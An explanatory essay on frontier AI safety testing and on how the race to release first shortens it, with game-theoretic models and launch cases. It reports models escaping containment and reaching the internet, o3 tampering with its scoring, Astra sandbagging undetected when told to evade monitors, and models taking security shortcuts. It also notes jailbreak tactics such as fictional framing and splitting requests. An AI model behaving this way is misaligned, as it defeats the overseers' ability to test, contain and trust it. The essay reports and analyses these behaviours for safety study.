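# Who is responsible for safety-testing frontier AI when developers race to release first

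## What safety testing is and who takes part in it

Safety testing in artificial intelligence (AI) checks what harm a model could do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards work. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. To test a model, researchers typically give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

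Developers run most of these tests on their own models, and they also profit from releasing them before a rival does. Governments, courts and specialist testing organisations also play a part, usually a smaller and later one. Who does what depends a good deal on how far along a model is.

### One model, from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and wrote at some length about the weeks before, which makes it a convenient model to follow.

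The developer first trains the model by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output), initially on large amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint. Testers can examine a checkpoint from halfway through training much as they would the finished model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, collects companies' promises about when they will test. Meta runs an initial set of tests on a first checkpoint and tests more thoroughly if the results warrant it. Microsoft tests during the first phase of training, after it, and again before deployment.

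During reinforcement learning, a model may write and run code that can do damage if it reaches other people's computers. This is the reason for containment, the technical barriers that keep a model in training or under test away from outside systems. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation. Theft is the other danger at this stage. Stopping work on a model or withdrawing a product does not remove this danger because, as METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025, a trained model's weights can be stolen for as long as the company has them.

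*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused part of Astra's training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke out of a test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra itself might be too good at hacking. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI committed to slowing the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its frontier safety policy required. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules on which test results require which safeguards; METR counted twelve companies with one in December 2025. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level of capability, and also during development for one at the "Critical" level, regardless of release plans.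 On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had put at that level.

Developers usually use a model for their own work before releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment, and the term also covers models that are never released. According to IT之家, OpenAI employees can give such a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, which raises the risks. METR worried that an employee might secretly misuse a powerful model, or that the model might pursue a goal nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights off the company's machines. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions an alignment evaluation for Astra that can block internal use. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what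 its developer intends.

OpenAI released Astra to the public in steps. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Some users will try to use the model to cause harm, and together they have more time and more ideas than any test team. Testing therefore continues after release, and OpenAI also runs automated monitoring wherever its customers' copies of Astra use tools.

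Outside evaluators are organisations that test a model or its safeguards without belonging to the developer. One of them, Apollo Research, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code and conversations with researchers among the things they may see, depending on the assessment.

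### Four kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do, including things its developer would never let it do for a customer. For example, testers might give the model a program with a known security flaw and see whether it finds the flaw. They often use a version that does not refuse, since a model that declines a dangerous task may still be able to perform it. METR quotes OpenAI as treating even these results as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip a model. Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks built on known software flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI retested it on 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

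For a while, a low score on tests like these was the whole argument for release. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from January 2025, described the reasoning that if a model cannot do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the argument would have to shift to something like "it cannot do dangerous things while we are watching it this closely". That shift has happened with Astra, at least for hacking. OpenAI's own tests found the dangerous ability, so the company's case for release had to rest on other evidence.

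Some of that evidence came from behaviour tests, which look at what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Testers give the model a task it cannot finish honestly, leave a shortcut within reach, and count how often the model takes it. OpenAI built a test of this sort from the hardest tasks in a hacking evaluation, where the shortcut involved the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, took the shortcut in 56% of tests, while Astra never took it.

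That zero should be treated with some caution because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when instructed to evade its monitors. Nobody has shown that Astra did this in the bait test, but its ability to do so on request makes every good result a little harder to interpret.

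Safeguard tests check whether someone who wants to misuse a model can get past its protections. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. If the model refuses a request, a tester might claim to be writing a novel or split the request into harmless-looking pieces. On OpenAI's collection of such attempts in cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI has automated filters and account monitoring as further protection. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports Anthropic's point that counting refusals can mislead, because a model that refuses every question about self-harm will score well but fail a person who needed a humane answer. Anthropic prefers to simulate a whole conversation and fails the model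 if any response is inappropriate.

Containment tests check the developer's computers as much as the model. An engineer can put a harmless program inside the sealed environment and have it try every known route to the internet, all of which should be blocked. A pass covers only the routes that somebody thought of, and a more capable model may find another. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured part of the network, according to IT之家, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

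No single one of these tests settles whether to go ahead, so someone has to combine the results. One proposed way to do this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case for a training run might argue that the model cannot do a certain kind of damage, or that it could but containment would prevent it, and support each claim with test results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases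 as an aspiration and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Responsibility for safety testing can mean carrying out the test, deciding what to do about the results, checking that the testers did it properly, or answering for the harm if it goes wrong. These responsibilities can easily fall to different parties.

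Suppose a company, Northgate, has a new model and wants to know whether users could get it to help with an attack on a water supply. It hires an outside evaluator, whose testers spend two weeks trying, and the model refuses 97% of their requests. Northgate's chief executive reads the report, decides that this rate is good enough, and releases the model. A government institute checks the evaluator's records and confirms that the testers followed the agreed method, which covered only requests in English. Some months later, a man asks in Portuguese, gets the model's help, and cuts off a town's water for two days. The town sues, and a court orders Northgate to pay.

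The evaluator carried out the test, the chief executive decided, the institute checked, and the company paid for the harm with its shareholders' money. The evaluator and the institute both did what they had agreed to do, but it is much less clear who was responsible for asking whether testing in English was enough.

The table gives the usual position of each party in late 2026. Details differ between companies and countries.

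| Party | Carries out tests | Decides what follows | Checks the testing | Answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | Yes, most of them | Recommend | Review results internally | Mainly through their employer |
| Executives | No | Yes, including release | Set the internal procedure | To the board, and through the company in court |
| Board | No | Can have a say in high-risk cases at some companies | Receives safety reports | To the company's owners, and through the company in court |
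| Outside evaluators | Some, by agreement with the developer | No | Yes, as far as the developer gives them access | Mostly with their reputation |
| Government institutes | Some | No, though they can advise | In part, by comparing their own results with the developer's | To their own government |
| Regulators | Seldom | Only where a law gives them the power | Can investigate | Can pursue the company |
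| Courts | No | Can order a company to act or stop | After the event, from the evidence | Decide who pays |

The entries for staff and boards draw partly on *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Among government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute actively tests models. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Regulators and courts differ from the other groups in the last column because their role is to hold others accountable. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide investigation by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and ITPro reports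 that California sued OpenAI that November.

### Where things stand at the outset

The table's top two rows show that most of the testing and the decision to release sit inside one company. Kumari found in November 2026 that developers still did much of the testing in-house. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, leaves the final decision on release, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to the chief executive or a person the chief executive names. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily. NPR reported in September that no law yet required developers to bring in outside evaluators. Legal duties are also more limited before release. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to match Californian and European rules, and the framework's risk process covers models the company has deployed externally but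 covers internal use only in some cases.

The same company has reasons to hurry. Customers who build their products around the best available model may not switch when a rival catches up a few months later. Investors put money into the developer that seems to be ahead, and skilled researchers like to work there, which helps with the next model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that OpenAI described its own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage.

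Much of the possible harm, however, would fall on other people. Economists use the term externality for a harm or benefit that an activity brings to people who have no part in it, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. METR applies the term to frontier models, and contrasts them with cars and toys, where the main risk is to the buyer. A model that is stolen or escapes its developer's control can hurt people who never used it or knew it existed. If a developer spends two more weeks on testing, its own release is delayed, but most of the benefit may go to strangers who avoid an attack on their systems.

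## Why racing to release first reduces spending on safety

A developer with a rival has more to lose from extra weeks of testing, because the rival might release first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, argued that this pressure could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. They treated it as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each is tempted to leave that to the others.

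The argument that racing reduces safety spending depends on three premises: safety work uses time or computing power that the company could have used to get ahead, the first company to release gains more than the second, and part of the harm from a bad release falls on others. Each premise holds for some companies and kinds of testing but not for others, and the argument changes considerably depending on which one fails.

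### Safety work takes time and computing power

Red-teamers need days or weeks with a model that is nearly finished. Large evaluations use chips that could be training the next model, and the researchers who design these evaluations could be working on that model's abilities instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, and that a race would probably divert time and resources from safety research.

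Some safety work does not fit this description. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers began largely as alignment research, but it is also a large part of why chatbots do what their customers ask, so a company in a hurry has strong reason to do it. Such a company also has strong reason to run tests that use spare machines overnight, or that catch faults early when they are much less expensive to fix than after release. Racing does not reduce spending on this kind of safety work, and may increase it.

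The premise is most convincing for work that customers wouldn't notice, such as checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, looking for leaks in the containment around a training run, or waiting for an outside evaluator to finish. A race would therefore probably change the mix of testing as well as the total. Companies would keep testing for the embarrassing answers that users see every day, but spend less on tests for rare disasters.

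### The first to arrive gains more

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) collects several reasons why releasing early might benefit a developer. Users' prompts and corrections help improve the model, which attracts more users. A developer with a better model in-house can use it to build the next one faster. And an AI assistant that has learned a customer's habits is inconvenient to replace. The paper notes that other economists think the first effect may be weak in some markets.

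They then build a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its product immediately, or spend the first period testing it and release it in the second if the test finds nothing wrong. A firm that releases alone in the first period keeps more than half the market after the other firm releases its product.

This example applies their rules to invented figures. A safe product earns 1 per period for a firm with the whole market, while an unsafe one costs the firm 5 before it withdraws the product. Each firm's product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other's. The test never misses a problem, and both periods count equally. A firm that releases an untested product alone in the first period therefore loses an average of 0.2 in that period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). A single firm would test first, and so would two firms that made the decision together.

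If the early firm keeps 70% of the market instead of 50%, the head start is worth 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128, because both products are safe 64% of the time. That is less than the 0.2 lost by releasing early, so neither firm wants to go first. But if one firm expects the other to release early anyway, it will rush too. The two would share the first-period market, so each loses only 0.1 by releasing early and avoids the 0.128 loss of being late. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. If the early firm keeps only 50% of the market, the head start is worth nothing and both firms test. If it keeps 90%, the head start is worth 0.256 and both firms rush whatever they believe about each other.

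The argument depends heavily on how large the advantage of being first is, and companies could misjudge it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this objection about rivalry between countries. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the gain when they treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. It adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, in which case much of the lead a country hoped for may never appear.

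### Part of the harm falls on others

A company that had to pay for all the damage its model did would pay for safety testing to reduce that bill. Choi and colleagues show that a developer that pays for only part of the damage doesn't always release too early, because it also captures only part of the benefit. The rest goes to others, such as customers, who usually value a product at more than they pay for it. Suppose a developer without rivals captures a third of the total benefit and would pay for a third of the total harm. The two gaps offset each other, and the developer picks the same release date as a planner who counted all the benefits and harms. If it would pay for only a tenth of the harm, it releases too readily. When there are two firms, Choi and colleagues find that competition for market share can bring the release forward even if courts set liability correctly.

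Even the risk of a disaster that would hurt the company itself may not stop it from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the usual case for delaying a risky investment doesn't hold when a disaster would strike both rivals no matter which of them caused it. In the standard theory of investment, a costly and irreversible step that may fail is worth delaying, and the larger the loss from a mistake, the stronger the reason to wait. But suppose a company sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from the first extremely powerful system. If the company drops out, a rival builds the system and gets the prize, and the 10% chance of catastrophe remains.

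This argument only works if the rival would carry on regardless and would be just as dangerous. A company has a good reason to stop if doing so would slow the others down. If it thinks it is more careful than its rivals, it has a reason to keep going, but that belief is easy to hold and suits its interests.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the argument as a small mathematical model. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI succeeds with probability 0.6 and causes a disaster with probability 0.4.

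A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model includes only the competing teams. A disaster is equally bad for all of them, including the one that causes it, so every team has full reason to fear it.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by *D* = 0.1, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing any level below 0.4. Winning at just under 0.4 is worth just under 0.4 to the follower. If the follower doesn't overtake, the leader succeeds half the time, and the follower values that success at 0.5, for an expected value of 0.25. The follower therefore does better by cutting its precautions and winning. The leader can anticipate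 this, so it has to lower its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile.

Call the leader's safety *s*. The follower needs a level below *s* − *D* to win, so winning is worth at most *s* − *D* to it, while standing aside is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It stands aside as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*,

which rearranges to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if that comes to more than 1. This is the rule that Armstrong and colleagues give for the case where everyone's capability is public.

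With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.3, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Less enmity has the same effect as a longer lead. If *e* drops to 0.25, a team that is 0.1 ahead can double its safety to 0.4. A close follower makes the leader less safe even though the follower never builds anything.

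Armstrong and colleagues also examine what happens when teams know less and when there are more teams. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, μ. When the ceiling is high, ability decides the race and cutting corners gains little. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
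| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

(The zero is a borderline case. With slightly more enmity it becomes a positive number.)

Disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, both in the table and throughout the paper's results. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes large risks to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge do neither. Adding teams raises the danger in every row of the table, but it can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come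 first in a bigger field.

Emery-Xu's later paper, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, complicates the result on information. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races, roughly those where a small advantage is almost sure to win. The lower two rows of the table happen to show the same order, though Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite order when enmity is at its maximum and ability counts for more. This matters in practice because publishing test results shows rivals how strong a model is, and the theory does not settle whether that makes them more or less careful.

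The 80% figure depends on assuming that safety subtracts from speed one for one, and that the race happens once and has a single winner, so it isn't a forecast. Real developers release a model, lose the lead, and release another. I expect the relation between safety and the size of the lead to hold in a more realistic setting, since a developer with a large lead can accept a delay that would make a closely followed one lose its place.

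### People playing the race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this general kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

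Only the winner risked a setback from choosing Unsafe, and a setback wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved the risk.

The temptation to play Unsafe is strong even at 90%. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who also plays Safe every round ties and earns 59 units in all. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright but runs a 10% risk of losing everything, and earns about 99 units on average.

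From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58.4% of the time overall, with rates of 64.0% when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The data supported neither of the two predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how they played. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often in a direct comparison, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the regressions.

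The finding in the paper's title came from exploring the data afterwards, and it is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind went with roughly a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the same analysis gave slightly lower estimated odds of choosing Unsafe the further behind they were. The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just done so. This association fell just short of significance in the preregistered form of the analysis, and the researchers caution against treating any of these associations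 as causal.

The experiment also had no comparison group of people playing without a rival. It shows that people will often accept a serious risk of losing their winnings to get ahead, but it cannot show how much more safely they would have played without a race.

Companies differ from these players in other ways, some of which might make them more careful and some less. Participants had two minutes to decide and could win £2, while a company has months, billions of dollars at stake, staff who may object and a reputation to protect. The setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, but an AI accident may hurt people who took no part. Players might have behaved better or worse if their choices had endangered a stranger's earnings. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reuse the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* to study AI models as players. They accept that it does not fully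 model a real AI company, but value the control it gives over the conditions.

### Whether more competitors make it worse

Every race in the experiment had two players, so it didn't test the effect of the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines that effect with a model in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but it delays AGI's arrival and reduces the firm's chance of reaching it first.

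When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a hypothetical example, one firm with 100 units might spend 50 on safety, while ten firms with 10 units each might spend 2 each, for a total of 20. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end badly.

The model also has a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, yet the firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well race and hope to win. This would explain why some executives publicly warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions to build it. It does not show that the warnings are sincere, since a company could also issue them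 for publicity.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra money or computing power can make the outcome safer because a developer can spend on both safety and speed, while above it the extra resources increase the risk. Nobody knows whether the number of frontier developers today is above or below the critical number, because that threshold depends on quantities such as the chance of catastrophe, about which experts disagree widely.

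A year earlier, one of the three authors had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players who compete by engaging in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In the model, the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but adding more reduces recklessness. How far everyone goes depends only on the most reckless player, even when the players value the prize differently.

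The theory therefore gives fairly good reason to expect a developer with a close rival to be less careful than one without, but much weaker reason to expect a sixth developer to make things worse. Simulations have not helped much so far. When Pham and colleagues had AI models play races with three to five players, the pattern varied between models, and some models could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the game.

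### When competition makes products safer

Competition improves safety in many markets, and probably in part of the AI market too. A bank that wants an AI model to handle customers' accounts, for example, can try out two developers' models and reject the one that leaks data or invents transactions. These failures happen often enough to show up in a trial, and they hurt the bank itself. The bank will therefore pay more for the model that avoids them, and a developer that skimps on testing for them loses the sale.

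Customers have to be able to tell the difference, though. In the Northgate example, the testers tried only requests in English, and no buyer would have discovered this by using the product. The buyers also had little reason to look, because the people who lost their water were not their neighbours. Customers shopping for a coding assistant likewise have little reason to check whether it would help someone make biological weapons, and they wouldn't find out by using it, because the most dangerous model may write code as well as the safest one.

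Concern for reputation can give developers a reason to prevent some harms that their customers do not suffer themselves. An accident that makes the news can frighten off buyers and investors, and bring in regulators. Commercial self-interest may have contributed to OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026, since another escape so soon after the Hugging Face break-in would have looked very bad. But reputation works best as an incentive when accidents are small, frequent and easy to trace. It gives a company little guidance about a disaster that has never happened, and if the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, careful developers' reputations suffer too.

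A market that rewards safety can also reward early release. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that released early and is still selling in the second period has shown that its product is safe, while a newcomer's product may still be in doubt. Choi and colleagues note that the early firm's larger market share can therefore be seen as a premium for safety. But the firm earned its record by releasing before anyone knew whether the product was safe. If buyers trust a track record more than a test report, developers have a reason to release early.

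In the same model, competition can also delay release. If the two firms' products are similar and testing is not very informative, each firm can learn a lot by watching what happens to the other's product, so each would like the other to go first. This happens at higher levels of risk than the race to the bottom does. At still higher levels, neither firm releases early, with or without competition. Choi and colleagues consider the delay a market failure because the firms would earn more in total if both released, but someone mainly worried about accidents might welcome it.

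Competition is likely to raise safety when buyers can see how safe a product is and care about it, when companies quickly suffer the consequences of accidents they cause, and when delaying a release loses them little market share. These conditions hold fairly well for everyday reliability, but almost none of them hold for the rare, severe harms to outsiders that frontier safety testing mostly looks for.

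Models disagree about whether a developer can slow its rivals by slowing down itself. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the developer with the highest score always wins, so a leader that adds too much safety lets the follower overtake it. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, speed improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee a win, and a firm that convincingly commits to more safety gives the others reason to slow down too. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing when most spending on safety takes place inside the company, where rivals cannot see it.

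## Evidence that competition has shortened or weakened testing

Evidence of hurried testing comes mainly from staff who talk to journalists, outside testers who describe how long they had, and documents developers publish about themselves. Unhappy staff are more likely than contented ones to talk to journalists, and developers choose what to publish. The best-documented cases date from 2024 and 2025 and concern models that newer ones have since replaced.

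### GPT-4o and o1

OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google, according to people familiar with the launch. One of these people said that the safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. They pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not change.

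A *Washington Post* investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, in a single week. The tests were part of a new programme, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before this testing had begun. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the *Post* that a week was sufficient, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. The team had agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

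That week was only part of the testing. OpenAI wrote in its own account of GPT-4o that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024, though about the last six weeks came after the launch, when OpenAI was still holding back some multimedia features. The company had compressed the tests for the rarest and most serious harms, whose absence customers would be least likely to notice.

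The launch date seems to have limited testing more than money did. The team spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities, and later that year OpenAI sought as much as $7 billion from investors. Another two weeks of testing would probably have cost little by comparison, but it would have delayed the launch until after Google's event.

It is less clear that the hurry led to a bad decision. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had not finished or verified all the tests by the launch, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. A researcher later found signs that GPT-4o exceeded the company's limit for persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. A "high" rating would have ruled out release under OpenAI's rules at the time. OpenAI replied that the higher scores came from a flaw in the later tests, and that only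 its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. Even if OpenAI was right about the scores, it settled the matter after releasing the model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that in April 2025 the company moved persuasion out of its safety framework and now handles it through other means, such as limits on political campaigning with its products.

A similar dispute surrounded OpenAI's September 2024 launch of o1, a reasoning model. Some staff thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. One source told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted a quick launch largely to convince investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. Two members of the board's safety committee responded that the release demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safeguards. If the source was right, competition put pressure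 on the safety teams partly through investors, who wanted to see that OpenAI was ahead before they provided more funding.

### From months to days

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, while testers had days for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, and sometimes less than a week according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the newspaper's sources attributed the rush to competition with Meta,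 Google and xAI.

The *Financial Times* also criticised the content of the tests. Someone might misuse a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a subject such as virology, to bring out abilities the ordinary version does not show. OpenAI had committed to testing for this, but the newspaper reported that it had done so only with older and less capable models. Some tests also used checkpoints, which are earlier versions of a model, instead of the final model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

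The comparison between six months and a few days may exaggerate the change. For GPT-4o, one week and nearly four months were both accurate figures for different parts of the testing. An evaluator who had o3 for five days could truthfully say so even if OpenAI had spent much longer on tests the evaluator never saw. The reports are good evidence that individual testers had less time, but weaker evidence about total testing time.

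METR said it had little time to test o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released at the same time. OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's tests, said METR's work spanned 15 days, used earlier versions of the models and drew on a subset of OpenAI's own results. METR still found that o3 cheated in about 1% of all its attempts. In one task, making a piece of code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts.

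METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, and it saw no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities. But it warned that o3's outputs might not have revealed such hiding, and that detecting it reliably would probably require examining a model's internal reasoning. More days of testing would therefore have been of limited help without better access.

In July 2025 Altman indefinitely postponed another OpenAI release, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, as Liberal.gr, a Greek news site relaying TechCrunch, reported. He wanted more safety tests because nobody can recall weights once they are public. On the same day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open model. Before releasing the delayed model as gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, the kind of test the *Financial Times* had found missing.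 METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, though the review was narrow and OpenAI had to approve what METR published about it.

Here a developer waited while a rival launched, contrary to what we would expect from a simple account of racing. But safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. OpenAI's vice-president in charge of the open model said the company wanted to be proud of it in every respect. OpenAI also had more reason to be careful than with a model it runs on its own machines, because it could not correct a mistake after release.

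### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. The company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments and their results (Fortune, 2025).

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group critical of the company, dates the first model card to 16 April, almost a month after the public got access to the model. The card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune. On 28 April Google added that outside testers had examined the model, but it did not name them. A longer report appeared in late June. In August a group of British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust (Fortune, 2025).

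Google said it had tested the model before release. According to Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports*, Google said the model was still experimental and that it would publish a model card once the model was public and stable. Google DeepMind later told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those that had checked Gemini 2.5.

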